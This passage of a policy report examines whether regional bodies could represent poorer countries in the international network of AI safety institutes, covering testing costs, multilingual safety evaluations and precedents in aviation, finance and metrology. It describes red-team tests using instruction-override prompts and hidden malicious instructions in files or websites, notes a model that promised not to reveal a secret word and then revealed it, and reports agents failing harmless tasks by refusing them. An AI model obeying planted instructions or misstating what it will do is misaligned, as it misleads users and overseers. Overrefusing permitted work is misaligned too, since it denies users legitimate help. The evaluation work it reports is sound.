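Better records would help settle some of these arguments. On the same panel as Thigo, the researcher Chinasa Okolo, a co-author of the Brookings brief, complained that searching for "Africa" in databases of AI incidents returns material about African Americans. She gave examples of harm that the databases miss, including automated grading systems that caused problems for students at African universities. The AU or the Africa AI Council could start a shared database with a few staff and no authority over anyone. It would give a future delegate evidence that the Network's other members lack.

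A delegate would also need to explain whom they represented, because the councils' names are becoming confusing. In October 2026 another group, the Africa Public Interest AI Council, announced that it would advise governments on local languages, data ownership and AI's risks to democracy, according to Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* It is separate from Smart Africa's council.

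### Latin America, the Caribbean, the Gulf and the Pacific

None of the Network's ten members is a Latin American, Caribbean, Gulf or Pacific island state. General regional organisations could have a mandate to represent some countries in these regions, but they would have to add AI testing to jobs created for other purposes.

Latin America has no close equivalent of the AU. The Organization of American States includes the United States, which already has a seat, and the trade bloc Mercosur covers only part of the region. In 2023 ministers from Latin America and the Caribbean signed a declaration in Santiago on ethical AI and began to discuss an intergovernmental AI council. Agreeing on ethics principles does not equip the region to test models, but such a council could appoint a delegate. Latin American countries could also share language tests more easily than African countries could, because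 most of their people speak Spanish or Portuguese.

The Caribbean Community may be a better fit for a regional AI safety body. Most of its members are too small to pay for national institutes, and they already share a public health agency and an examinations council. A few AI testers at a regional university would be a modest addition to these shared institutions.

The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council could easily afford a joint institute but would have difficulty agreeing on one, because the council's important decisions require unanimity and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates compete to lead the region in AI. Either country could pay for a national institute and might prefer to seek its own seat.

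Tuvalu, a Pacific island state of around 10,000 people, could not staff an institute at any price. But it belongs to the Pacific Islands Forum with Australia, which has an institute and a seat in the Network. Australia could send the forum's members the Network's drafts and pass on their comments, as Kenya and Singapore could do for their neighbours. The island states would then depend on a much larger country to report their views fairly, so they should ask to see what it sends.

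## Can a regional body test advanced AI models for its members?

A regional team could test any publicly available model, and could do it for ten countries almost as easily as for one. Unreleased models are much harder to get access to, because the companies that build them and those companies' home governments show them to very few outsiders.

### What a testing team needs

Testers need computing power, test material, access to the model and, for dangerous subjects, a secure place to work. Britain's institute, AISI, has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion. No regional body outside Europe could soon match those resources.

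Much smaller teams can still do useful work. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects. In one, Sunbird AI in Uganda used only about 20 processor-hours to study how much recorded speech a system needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. In another, South African universities tested language models on tweets in five languages with their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Neither project looked for dangerous abilities in a frontier model, and all twelve relied on temporary grants, credits or partnerships. None combined dedicated computers with a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Member governments could give a regional body all three.

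Computing power and software are easy to share, since a tester in Laos can run a model on a rented machine in Singapore. Test questions about fraud or privacy are also easy to share, but more sensitive material is not. According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's institute recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods openly but withhold test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Publishing this data could help attackers. The questions could also end up in the training data of future models, which would then score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

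Classified knowledge is the hardest to share. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a biological weapon, a tester must know where amateurs usually fail, and governments that know this keep it secret. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest sharing methods for such tests only among institutes that already exchange intelligence and have suitable security. Some members of ASEAN and the African Union don't trust one another, so a secure building would not be enough to make such sharing possible in either body. Their testers would do better to start by testing models for fraud risks, privacy problems and failures in local languages.

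### The cost of sharing a team

Sharing a team saves money because the members split its fixed cost, but each new member also brings extra work. A simple formula shows both effects:

cost per member = F/n + c + k(n)

F is the team's fixed yearly cost and n is the number of members. Serving each member adds a cost c, such as paying speakers of its languages. Each member also spends k(n) on coordinating with the others, an amount that usually rises as the group grows.

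For a large team, F can be the British institute's £66 million, or about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That article reported in October 2026 that the institute would get another £120 million. For a small team, F can be the $10 million that CFG recorded for the US institute in 2024/25. That figure is old, but Canada planned to spend a similar amount per year (C$50 million over five years).

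The other numbers are assumptions. The table treats each institute's whole budget as fixed and sets c at $0.5 million. Coordination costs each member either $0.1 million (cheap) or $0.5 million (costly) for every other member. All results are in millions of dollars a year.

| Members | Small team, cheap coordination | Small team, costly coordination | Large team, cheap coordination | Large team, costly coordination |
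|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 18.7 | 20.3 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 13.9 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few members. With a small team and cheap coordination, going from one member to five saves each country $7.6 million, while going from five to ten saves only another $0.5 million. If coordination is costly, expanding a small team's membership from five countries to ten raises the cost for each country. A large team has more fixed costs to share, so expanding to ten members still lowers each country's cost.

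Sharing stops saving money when k(n) reaches F − F/n. For ten members sharing a small team, that threshold is $9 million each, which seems far more than they would spend on meetings and paperwork. But if every member deals separately with every other member at the higher rate, the saving disappears at 20 members. At 55, the size of the African Union, each would pay about $28 million, far more than for an institute of its own. Members can avoid this by dealing with one secretariat or a small committee, so that k(n) changes little as more members join.

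However, comparing a shared body with a national institute makes sharing look better than it is. Laos and Malawi are unlikely to spend $10 million a year on testing AI, so their choice is between paying perhaps $2.4 million and paying nothing. They might reasonably choose to pay nothing unless richer members or donors cover part of their share.

In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheaper tests could underestimate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If ten governments relied on the same cheap test, any underestimate would mislead all of them.

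### Testing in ten languages

The Network's joint exercises are the best evidence that countries can divide up this work. In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The American team ran a knowledge test in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions.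 A third language model scored the answers, and people who knew each language then checked them.

An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, and were weakest against attempts to override instructions. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages, so a region can't assume that English is always the safest language and test only the others.

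The automated scorer was less reliable than the averages suggest. It disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. In a typical disagreement, a model began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the scorer accepted the answer because of the warning. The reviewers found 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers unacceptable, and the scorer flagged 41 of those. For the other model, it flagged 11 of 30. These figures may overstate its reliability, because the reviewers could see its ratings and may have followed some of them.

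Most of the results came from a single run per language, with few reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little. The division of labour is more useful to a regional body than the exact scores. In the cost formula, F would be the cost of Singapore's team and c the cost of the language reviewers.

### What speakers of the languages noticed

Kenya's reviewers found that the automated scorer had not recognised a Kiswahili answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. They also saw a model write that it would not reveal a secret word and then reveal it. Some answers to Kiswahili prompts came back entirely in English. A team that looked only at the scores would have missed much of this.

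Canada's institute handled Cantonese. Its translation software kept confusing the language with Mandarin, so a native speaker had to correct a lot of text. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would have been legal there.

The reviewers judged the Hong Kong Cantonese answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. People in Hong Kong or Malaysia might have judged some answers differently. Speaking the language is therefore not quite enough to judge an answer, and a regional body could improve on the Network by using reviewers from several countries. An East African team, for example, could ask reviewers in both Kenya and Tanzania to check the same Kiswahili answers and find out whether a disagreement came from the language or from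 local law.

### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, was harder because the models had to use tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports one part of it, which tested two models on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. Some tasks openly asked the model to do something harmful. In others the request was harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the model had to notice that it was about to share a password.

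One agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent. A low score could mean that an agent was dangerous, overcautious or incompetent, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing to do it or being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks failed for these reasons.

Translation caused some of the technical failures. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the matching tool, the agent couldn't find that person. The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and about 1,000 tools. A regional body planning such a test would need programmers and translators to work together, which would probably make c higher than the $0.5 million assumed above.

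Automated scoring also became less reliable. The two scorers' results differed from those of human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the scorer and the language. The scorer whose developer claimed support only for English was generally worse. Both scorers were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human reviewers, so a team cannot correct the scores by subtracting the same number of points in every language.

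In the other part of the exercise, Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia tested the hacking skills of two open-source models. They used 40 professional-level challenges and 79 generally easier ones, gave the models ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. The choice of challenges affected the success rate most. Five attempts gave results almost as stable as ten. Raising the amount of text a model could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) hardly helped.

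It would be risky for a poor regional body to use this to justify short tests, given Britain's later warning about cyber evaluations with small token budgets. The models in the 2025 exercise often wasted their extra tokens or stopped early, but newer ones may use them better. A team can check by giving a few tasks a much larger token budget and seeing whether the success rate rises.

### Who may test a model before its release

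The public exercises mostly used open-weight models, which anyone can download. Testing an unreleased model requires either the company's agreement or a legal power like the EU's. Access by agreement can end suddenly, as Britain's did in September 2026, and a power like the EU's works best after a model reaches the market. Regional bodies in Africa and Southeast Asia would depend on agreements with companies.

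In 2024, Adan, Guest and Araujo advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models. They recognised that access would let more institutes test the models and let companies deal with one set of procedures instead of several. But detailed technical information could help others copy a dangerous model, especially if it leaked from a member with weak cybersecurity. Companies and the US and British institutes would probably prefer to keep their separate arrangements. The Network also had no way to pressure companies, whereas the US and British governments could influence those operating in their countries.

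The security argument is weaker against a single regional laboratory. If ten countries share one secure team, a company has to trust one new group of testers instead of ten. But the laboratory would have to keep the model and the most dangerous details from the governments that pay for it. Those governments might accept a short report on whether a model passed and what they should do in response, though some would surely ask for more after a serious incident.

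The lack of pressure is a bigger problem. ASEAN AI Safe would have to offer an American company something useful, such as skilled testing in Lao, Khmer and Burmese. By September 2026 key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). A competent regional laboratory could ask for the same access, but a general promise does not oblige a company to choose that laboratory.

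Very few governments could test the most restricted models in 2026. The United States and Britain had the clearest access. Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, and India was still seeking access to Project Glasswing in July. Other governments may have had private agreements. Neither Southeast Asia nor Africa had a shared team that could have used such access.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos. A regional team without access to Mythos could test Fable immediately and learn how well its safeguards work in local languages, but it would learn much less about what the model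 could do if someone got past them.

### Who hears about a danger first

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* did not name the affected algorithms or explain the methods. The companies considered the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public, and had told the US government first.

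The US government then briefed Britain, which learned of the discovery this way despite having one of the world's best-funded AI safety institutes. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). The briefing probably came through the two countries' long security partnership and had little to do with their membership in the Network.

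Most governments would be in a worse position, and a regional testing team would not change that. The team could not have found the weaknesses without the unreleased models or equally capable ones, and the companies had good reason to tell as few people as possible.

A regional body could still help once some information was public. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer cryptographic standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. A secretariat could have sent that advice to ministries and central banks the same day, with a list of engineers who could help them follow it. They could have acted on it without knowing which algorithms were weak.

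### What a team can do without special access

Open-weight models are the obvious place to start, because a team can run them on its own computers, examine their inner workings and repeat a test without asking anyone. They are also catching up with closed models. The AI Security Institute found that they lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A region that tests open models carefully will learn roughly what closed models could do half a year earlier, at least in cybersecurity. This is too late to influence a closed model's release, but often early enough to warn hospitals and banks before criminals can download a model with similar abilities.

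A regional team can test released closed models with just an ordinary account, but the developer can end access or change the model between tests, so the team should record the exact version and keep the model's answers. It should also check the company's terms before promising to publish anything. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found that none of the commercial programmes giving African researchers free credits had made public its rules on what those researchers could publish.

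A team can also test the systems that people in the region use. The AI Security Institute summarises advice from Singapore's institute on testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions, since a model may behave differently once a company connects it to the company's data and tools. A bank in Nairobi or a ministry in Manila can give testers access to its chatbot even if the model's developer doesn't respond to them.

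The French institute advises teams that cannot test everything to first ask what decision the test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. They should then run a quick, light test for signs of a problem, and commit more resources only if they find any. Their report should be clear about the limits of what they did.

For example, ten governments might consider buying the same chatbot to answer tax questions. Their shared team could ask it 100 questions in each of ten languages and have two native speakers read every answer. If reading an answer took two minutes, the work would take about 67 hours, so 20 readers could finish in an afternoon. If the chatbot gave bad advice in only two languages, the team could test those two with more questions, and the governments could ask the seller to fix the problems before anyone signed a contract.

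## Have shared regional bodies worked in aviation, finance and measurement?

Small and poor countries have shared inspectors, board members and laboratories in other fields for decades. Regional aviation bodies are the closest match to a regional AI testing team, because they carry out technical checks for governments that lack the staff.

### Aviation: sharing inspectors

The Chicago Convention of 1944 makes each state responsible for overseeing its own airlines, airports and pilots. Many states cannot hire enough inspectors, so groups of them have set up regional safety oversight organisations. Such a body may give advice, carry out inspections but leave the decision to the national authority, or issue certificates itself. It doesn't usually speak for its members, which still represent themselves at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, and keep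 their legal responsibility for safety.

ICAO audits states with a standard list of questions on eight subjects, from pilot licensing to accident investigation. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies the auditors. The average score for 2022 to 2024 was 68.67 per cent, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. The score measures how well a government can supervise aviation, so a country with very few flights can score badly even if it has never had a crash.

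Jallow (2021), in *AFI Regional Safety Oversight Organization (RSOO) Study*, counted six of these bodies in Africa, with 43 of the continent's 54 states as members. Between 2012 and 2021, the average African score rose from 41 to about 58 per cent, the number of states scoring at least 60 per cent rose from 10 to 31, and accidents and deaths fell.

The body attached to West Africa's monetary union, UEMOA, appears to have succeeded. One of its eight members had reached 60 per cent in 2012, and seven had by 2021. The Banjul Accord Group also has its own body in West Africa, but the same four of its seven members had reached 60 per cent in both years.

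Jallow warns that the gains are hard to credit to the regional bodies, because ICAO, donors and the states themselves were all working on the same problems. The study's own figures are another reason for doubt. Seven countries that originally belonged to none of the six bodies averaged 57.77 per cent, almost equal to the African average and higher than the averages for members of three of the bodies. The comparison is rough because the seven include Egypt and Ethiopia, which have large airlines, and four of them had joined a Middle Eastern body by 2021. Still, if membership made a large difference, it would probably show in these figures.

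The African bodies had very few resources. Their yearly budgets in 2017 ranged from $1.25 million to $4 million, and in one body only one member was up to date with its payments. The East African agency had four technical staff for six countries. None of the six bodies could issue certificates, and five could not say how many licences and certificates their members had issued, basic information for planning inspections.

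Some members also weakened the shared body by continuing to build up their own staff, and a few of the strongest told Jallow that they didn't need its services. ASEAN AI Safe could have the same problem with Singapore and Malaysia.

Konzali, Foillard and Zizi (2025) found in *Follow-up Study for the Development and Implementation of a Strategic Plan* that much of this had not changed. They report that governments liked the workshops and training but often failed to put the jointly written rules into national law. Some treated their regional body as a service centre to call on when convenient. Seventeen African states belonged to more than one body in 2021, and the follow-up study found that few such states paid their share to each.

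A small charge on air tickets would give the bodies a steadier income. The UEMOA countries agreed in 2018 on 260 CFA francs per international passenger, less than half a US dollar, but Konzali and colleagues found that no African body was receiving money from such a charge by early 2025. Planning has also been slow. In 2017, African ministers asked for a strategy to strengthen the bodies. ICAO's *Review and Consideration of the AFI RSOO Strategic Plan and Roadmap* (2025) shows that in December 2025 a steering committee was still considering the strategy, which now runs to 2035.

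### The Pacific Aviation Safety Office

Ten Pacific countries belong to the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO), which became a regional safety body in 2008. According to ICAO's roadmap for the region (2026), 11 Pacific states scored an average of 36.79 per cent in 2019 and 36.73 per cent in 2025, while the world average rose from 66.59 to 70.29 per cent.

That looks like failure, but the scores are too old to prove it. ICAO audited only three of these states during the period. Nauru's score dates from 2008 and four others from 2010, and Kiribati and Tuvalu have never had an audit. Comparing members with non-members doesn't help either. In the roadmap's list of scores, the seven PASO members with an audit average 38.5 per cent, and so do the four states that have not joined its treaty. (Both figures are above the official average, probably because the list includes a newer result for Papua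 New Guinea.)

The clearest improvements came from national spending. Papua New Guinea scored 80.55 per cent in 2025 and Fiji 76.25 per cent in 2019. Each has more than 70 people working on oversight, while many of the other states have fewer than 15 to cover every technical subject. Papua New Guinea belongs to PASO, but ICAO attributes both countries' progress to their governments' commitment to trained staff.

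PASO could hardly have produced such results itself. It relied on contractors, whom the states paid for each job, and had no full-time inspector until it appointed one for airports in late 2025. In 2021, New Zealand agreed to give it NZ$9.1 million over five years, according to the Pacific Aviation Safety Office's *New Zealand five-year funding support for Pacific aviation safety and security* (2021). A revised treaty would let PASO do more for its members, but too few have ratified it.

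ICAO nevertheless wants to strengthen PASO, because most PASO members will probably never be able to afford a full set of inspectors. The roadmap would cost about $13 million up to 2030, and ICAO rates the risk of delay as high. ICAO's position is reasonable, because a weak regional body may still be Tuvalu's best option, even though Fiji did better by hiring its own staff.

In May 2025 ICAO added PASO to the organisations it may invite to suitable meetings, so that PASO could follow rule changes on behalf of members that cannot afford the travel. But according to the roadmap, PASO lacks the money and staff to attend, just as its members do. A regional AI body could easily win a seat in the Network and then be unable to attend for the same reasons.

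### Money laundering: a voice or only duties?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, but FATF (2025) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in the wider network that applies its standards. Most of these jurisdictions take part through nine regional bodies.

These bodies evaluate their members' laws and enforcement, recommend improvements and study how criminals move money, according to the Eurasian Group's *FATF-style regional bodies*. Officials from other countries in the region usually do much of the evaluation, so they are likely to know the local conditions. A country whose evaluation finds major weaknesses can end up on FATF's public "grey list", which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with it.

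This pressure has changed laws. By FATF's own count, the share of assessed countries with satisfactory laws and regulations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent a decade later. Many countries were much worse at using those laws to catch criminals than at passing them. As in aviation, it is hard to separate what the regional bodies achieved from what governments did because they feared the list.

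The regional bodies give countries some voice, since they are associate members of FATF and countries can attend its plenary meetings through them. But U4's *The participation of low and middle-income countries* (2023), a briefing from an anti-corruption research centre, explains that FATF's members mostly set the standards. It cites critics who argue that richer countries still control the agenda and that FATF is not open about how much influence the others have. FATF's *Asia* describes the Asia/Pacific body's objective as making sure that its members implement the standards, and that description does not include helping them change the standards.

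So most countries have far more duties than influence. Some critics want poorer countries to be represented directly at FATF's plenary. Since 2024, FATF has invited a few members of regional bodies as guests, beginning with the Cayman Islands and Senegal. Two regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council, are full members of FATF, so a regional body can hold full membership if the existing members want it to.

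The AI Network's guidance, by contrast, is advisory, and countries outside the network have no duties under it. That could change if the guidance became the basis for national laws or trade rules. A regional AI body should therefore ask from the start for the right to comment on drafts, and for a published record of which comments changed the text. Without that record, its members could not tell whether their comments had any influence.

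### The International Monetary Fund: sharing a director

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble. It had 191 members by October 2024 (IMF, 2024), but its executive board has only 25 directors. The largest members, such as the United States, have one director each, while most other countries form groups called constituencies that each share one. In October 2024, the IMF's policy committee welcomed a third director for sub-Saharan Africa (IMF, 2024).

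An IMF director speaks and votes for the whole constituency. The director can describe disagreements within the group but must cast all its votes the same way. Members can't dismiss an elected director before the two-year term ends. This gives the director a lot of freedom, so it's important for members to choose someone they trust.

Directors for the IMF's African constituencies had a very heavy workload. Until 2024, two directors represented 45 countries, many of which had IMF loans that the board had to review. The board usually meets several times a week and works mostly from papers by the IMF's staff and management. Even with deputies and advisers, a director for 22 countries could not consult every capital on every paper.

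Both African constituencies rotated the director's post among their members in a fixed order. That is fair, but if 22 countries each held the post for one two-year term, a country would get a turn only every 44 years. Directors also left soon after they learned the job. Constituencies in which one large country always holds the post keep more experience, but the smaller members depend on that country's goodwill.

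Influence depends heavily on votes, which reflect the size of a country's economy. In the mid-2000s one African director represented 24 countries that together held 1.42 per cent of the votes. The board normally looks for consensus, so such a director can still persuade colleagues, but those colleagues can safely ignore an argument they don't like. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office credited the reforms of 2008 and 2010 with "a meaningful increase in the voice" of developing and emerging economies, though its *Governance of the IMF* (2018) also reported continuing problems.

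The third African director took office in November 2024, in the board's first expansion since 1992, according to MyJoyOnline's *Ivory Coast's Ouattara takes up third Sub-Saharan Africa seat*. The change needed 85 per cent of the total votes, as Business Today's *IMF Expands Executive Board to 25* explains, so the United States, with about 16 per cent, could have blocked it alone. The 45 countries now form three constituencies with an average of 15 members, which cuts each director's workload by a third. If countries take turns holding the seat for one term each, the wait falls to about 30 years.

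But the countries did not gain any votes. They now divide the same votes among three directors, so each director has fewer on average than before. All 54 African countries together hold 6.5 per cent of IMF votes, according to *Ivory Coast Gains Key IMF Seat as Sub-Saharan Africa Expands Influence*. An article on Afronomicslaw, a site on African economic law, argues that larger quotas, which determine most of a country's votes, would matter more than an extra director. It notes that 117 of the 275 IMF loan programmes completed over 20 years were in sub-Saharan Africa and only seven were in advanced economies.

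The critics are right about formal power, but extra directors may matter more in a body that seldom votes, because three people can attend more meetings and read more papers than two. That applies even more to the AI Network, which does not vote.

### Measurement: linking laboratories

Metrology is the science of measurement. Most countries have a national laboratory that keeps accurate standards for quantities such as mass and temperature, and local factories and hospitals check their instruments against those standards. For a scale in Kenya to agree with one in Germany, somebody has to compare the two countries' national laboratories.

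It would take far too long to send one object to every laboratory in the world. Instead, a few leading laboratories measure the same object and use their results to calculate a reference value. Six regional metrology organisations then run their own comparisons, and at least one laboratory in each takes part in both the world and the regional exercise. This linking laboratory connects the two sets of results:

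small laboratory's difference from the world value = (small laboratory − linking laboratory) + (linking laboratory − world value)

Suppose the linking laboratory's result for a one-kilogram weight was 3 micrograms above the world value, and a small laboratory's result in the regional comparison is 20 micrograms above the linking laboratory's. The small laboratory is therefore about 23 micrograms above the world value. If the two steps have independent uncertainties of 5 and 12 micrograms, the combined uncertainty is the square root of 5² + 12², or 13 micrograms. The small laboratory can thus learn roughly how accurate it is without being compared directly with most of the other laboratories.

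The CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement, a 1999 agreement, makes these results useful in trade. A laboratory lists what it can measure and how accurately. Experts from its own region check these claims, and experts from other regions can challenge them. Accepted claims go into a public database of about 25,000. A foreign regulator can then trust the laboratory's certificates without visiting it.

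A small state can take part in the international measurement system without a full laboratory. It can offer just one or two services, such as checking weights and thermometers, and send its own standards to another country for calibration. It can also join as an associate, which costs less than full membership and lets it participate in comparisons but not vote. The Caribbean Community became an associate in 2005 on behalf of several of its members. The 2024 proposals suggested a very similar arrangement for AI.

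The system also has weaknesses. Some comparisons last for years, and some small participants still have few or no services in the database. Checking so many claims became a burden, so a 2016 review recommended ways to reduce the work. Even so, metrology has the most convincing record of these four fields, because each comparison directly measures how well a laboratory does its job.

AI testers could copy the linking method with few resources and without a mandate from 11 governments. The Network already describes its work as measurement. Singapore's institute could run the same test on the same open-weight model in two exercises, one with other Network members and one with universities in Malaysia and Thailand. If the universities' scores were very different from Singapore's, the universities would know to check their prompts, settings and scoring.

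### The four fields compared

| Field | How countries take part | Shared work | Measured result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Each state represents itself at ICAO | Advice, training and inspections | African scores rose, but the regional bodies' share is unclear; most Pacific scores are old | Too little money and too few inspectors |
| Money laundering | Mostly through regional bodies with associate status | Evaluations and training | More countries have satisfactory laws, but many use them poorly | Countries must follow standards that others mostly wrote |
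| IMF | Most countries share a director | Speaking and voting on the board | A third African director reduced the number of countries per director | Few votes and heavy workloads |
| Measurement | National laboratories, or associate status for small states | Comparing laboratories and reviewing their claims | Published differences between laboratories | Slow comparisons and few services in some small states |

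### How AI differs

AI changes much faster than any of these fields. A 15-year-old aviation audit is out of date but may still be useful for understanding a country's laws, whereas a test of a 15-month-old AI model is very little help in judging what criminals can do with the newest one. The African aviation bodies spent eight years on a strategy. If an AI body took as long, developers would release many generations of models before it finished.

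The small number of AI developers is a good reason to expect a regional AI team to save more than the aviation bodies did. An aviation inspector has to visit each country's airlines and airports, so every new member adds a lot of work, whereas ten countries that use the same AI model can share most of one test.

However, an aviation authority can ground an airline, while few small countries could stop people from using a foreign AI model over the internet. FATF can put pressure on governments because banks around the world take its list into account, but no list of badly tested AI models has a comparable effect.

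Secrecy is also a problem in aviation, so ICAO publishes more detail about safety than about security. It publishes safety scores for individual Pacific states, but for security it gives only an average score of 49 per cent and reports eight serious concerns in three unnamed states. A regional AI body could similarly publish its results on local languages and fraud but restrict access to those on cyberattacks. However, aviation law gives inspectors access to aircraft and records, while AI testers outside the EU mostly have to ask for access.

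The largest difference is that AI has no agreed standard to inspect against. ICAO's auditors have a fixed list of questions, FATF has its recommendations, and metrologists have agreed units such as the kilogram. The Network's guidance explains how to run automated tests but does not define how safe a model must be. If two teams get different results from the same model, comparing the results will not prove which is right.

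A regional AI body would therefore have to help develop the methods it used. This requires better-trained staff than checking answers against a list does, which will make recruitment even harder than it was in aviation. But the need to develop methods also makes early participation more valuable. Most countries joined the work against money laundering after others had written the main rules, whereas the Network has only just begun to write guidance on testing AI agents.

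## Do regional bodies include countries that are now left out?

Regional bodies could nearly triple the number of countries formally represented in the Network. But inclusiveness also depends on how much those countries influence decisions and whether the work serves their needs. A shared seat could easily add countries without improving either.

### Counting the countries

The Network has eight member countries outside the EU, and the AI Office's seat covers the 27 EU states, including France. Together, these are 35 of the 193 UN members. The table adds other regional organisations one at a time, counting only UN members not already in an earlier row.

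| Group | Countries added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Network members outside the EU | 8 | 8 |
| European Union | 27 | 35 |
| ASEAN, without Singapore | 10 | 45 |
| African Union, without Kenya | 53 | 98 |
| Caribbean Community | 14 | 112 |
| Pacific Islands Forum, without Australia | 13 | 125 |
| Gulf Cooperation Council | 6 | 131 |
| All other UN members | 62 | 193 |

The African Union (AU) adds 53 countries rather than 54 because one of its members, the Sahrawi Republic in Western Sahara, is not in the UN.

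Giving ASEAN and the AU seats would raise the share of countries covered from 18 to 51 per cent. The share of people covered would rise less, from about 14 to 40 per cent, because neither organisation includes India or China, which together have just over a third of the world's population.

Even 98 is a generous figure, because it includes Timor-Leste, which the declaration on ASEAN AI Safe does not cover, and Myanmar, whose junta ASEAN keeps out of its summits. The AU suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after military coups. Suspended states take no part in AU decisions, so an AU delegate could hardly claim to have consulted those governments.

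### Countries with no suitable region

Of the 62 countries in the last row, 19 are in Latin America, where a regional seat looks possible because governments already meet about AI. *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a 2024 declaration in Montevideo that set out a regional roadmap and established yearly summits to review progress. The roadmap covers regulation, talent, vulnerable groups, the environment and training. It does not cover testing frontier models, but the summits could appoint a delegate.

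The other 43 countries are harder to match with a regional body. Norway and Switzerland could probably work through the EU, and so could countries that hope to join it, such as Moldova. South Asia has a regional association with eight members, but hostility between India and Pakistan has kept its leaders from holding a summit for most of the time since 2014. Mongolia, Turkey, Iran and North Korea have no regional organisation that could plausibly represent them on AI safety.

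A country's neighbours can also keep it out of a regional body. Israel spent decades outside the UN's regional groups because Arab states kept it out of the Asian one, and in 2000 it joined the Western European and Others Group. If the Network admitted countries only through regional bodies, neighbours could exclude a country for reasons unrelated to AI.

The groups don't have to be regional, however. At the International Monetary Fund, Switzerland shares a director with Poland, Serbia and several Central Asian countries. The Network could let any group of countries share a seat if they agreed on a delegate and paid for the work. Mongolia could then join South Korea, for example, or Nepal could join a group of small states that wanted to test the same health chatbots. This would help countries that can find partners, which North Korea probably couldn't.

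### Does coverage bring influence?

Only nine national governments send their own officials to the Network, while 26 EU states rely on the AI Office to represent them. So at most 35 of the 98 countries counted are actually represented. The other 63 have no delegate, because ASEAN AI Safe has not opened and the AU has no mandate to speak for its members in the Network.

Philip Thigo, Kenya's representative, thinks the problem is structural. In February 2026 he spoke in New Delhi at the launch of a research network for the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), he said that safety discussions had always excluded these countries and that Kenya was their only member in the Network. (Singapore, also a member, belongs to the UN's main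 group of developing countries but is too rich to be typical of them.) Thigo called the new research network "timely but also late".

Thigo named four gaps. Researchers in these countries lack computing power and experience in attacking models to find their weaknesses. The tests they inherit fit their languages and cultures badly. And a handful of institutions decide which risks to measure and what counts as safe performance, which Thigo considers a form of power even if nobody intends it.

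A regional seat would address all four problems only if it came with a laboratory. Without one, a delegate could object to the choice of tests but could not offer a better one. Sengupta describes Kenya's membership as important symbolic progress and notes that large differences in capacity remain. That seems a fair description, since Kenya contributed tasks to the Network's exercises but other institutes ran them.

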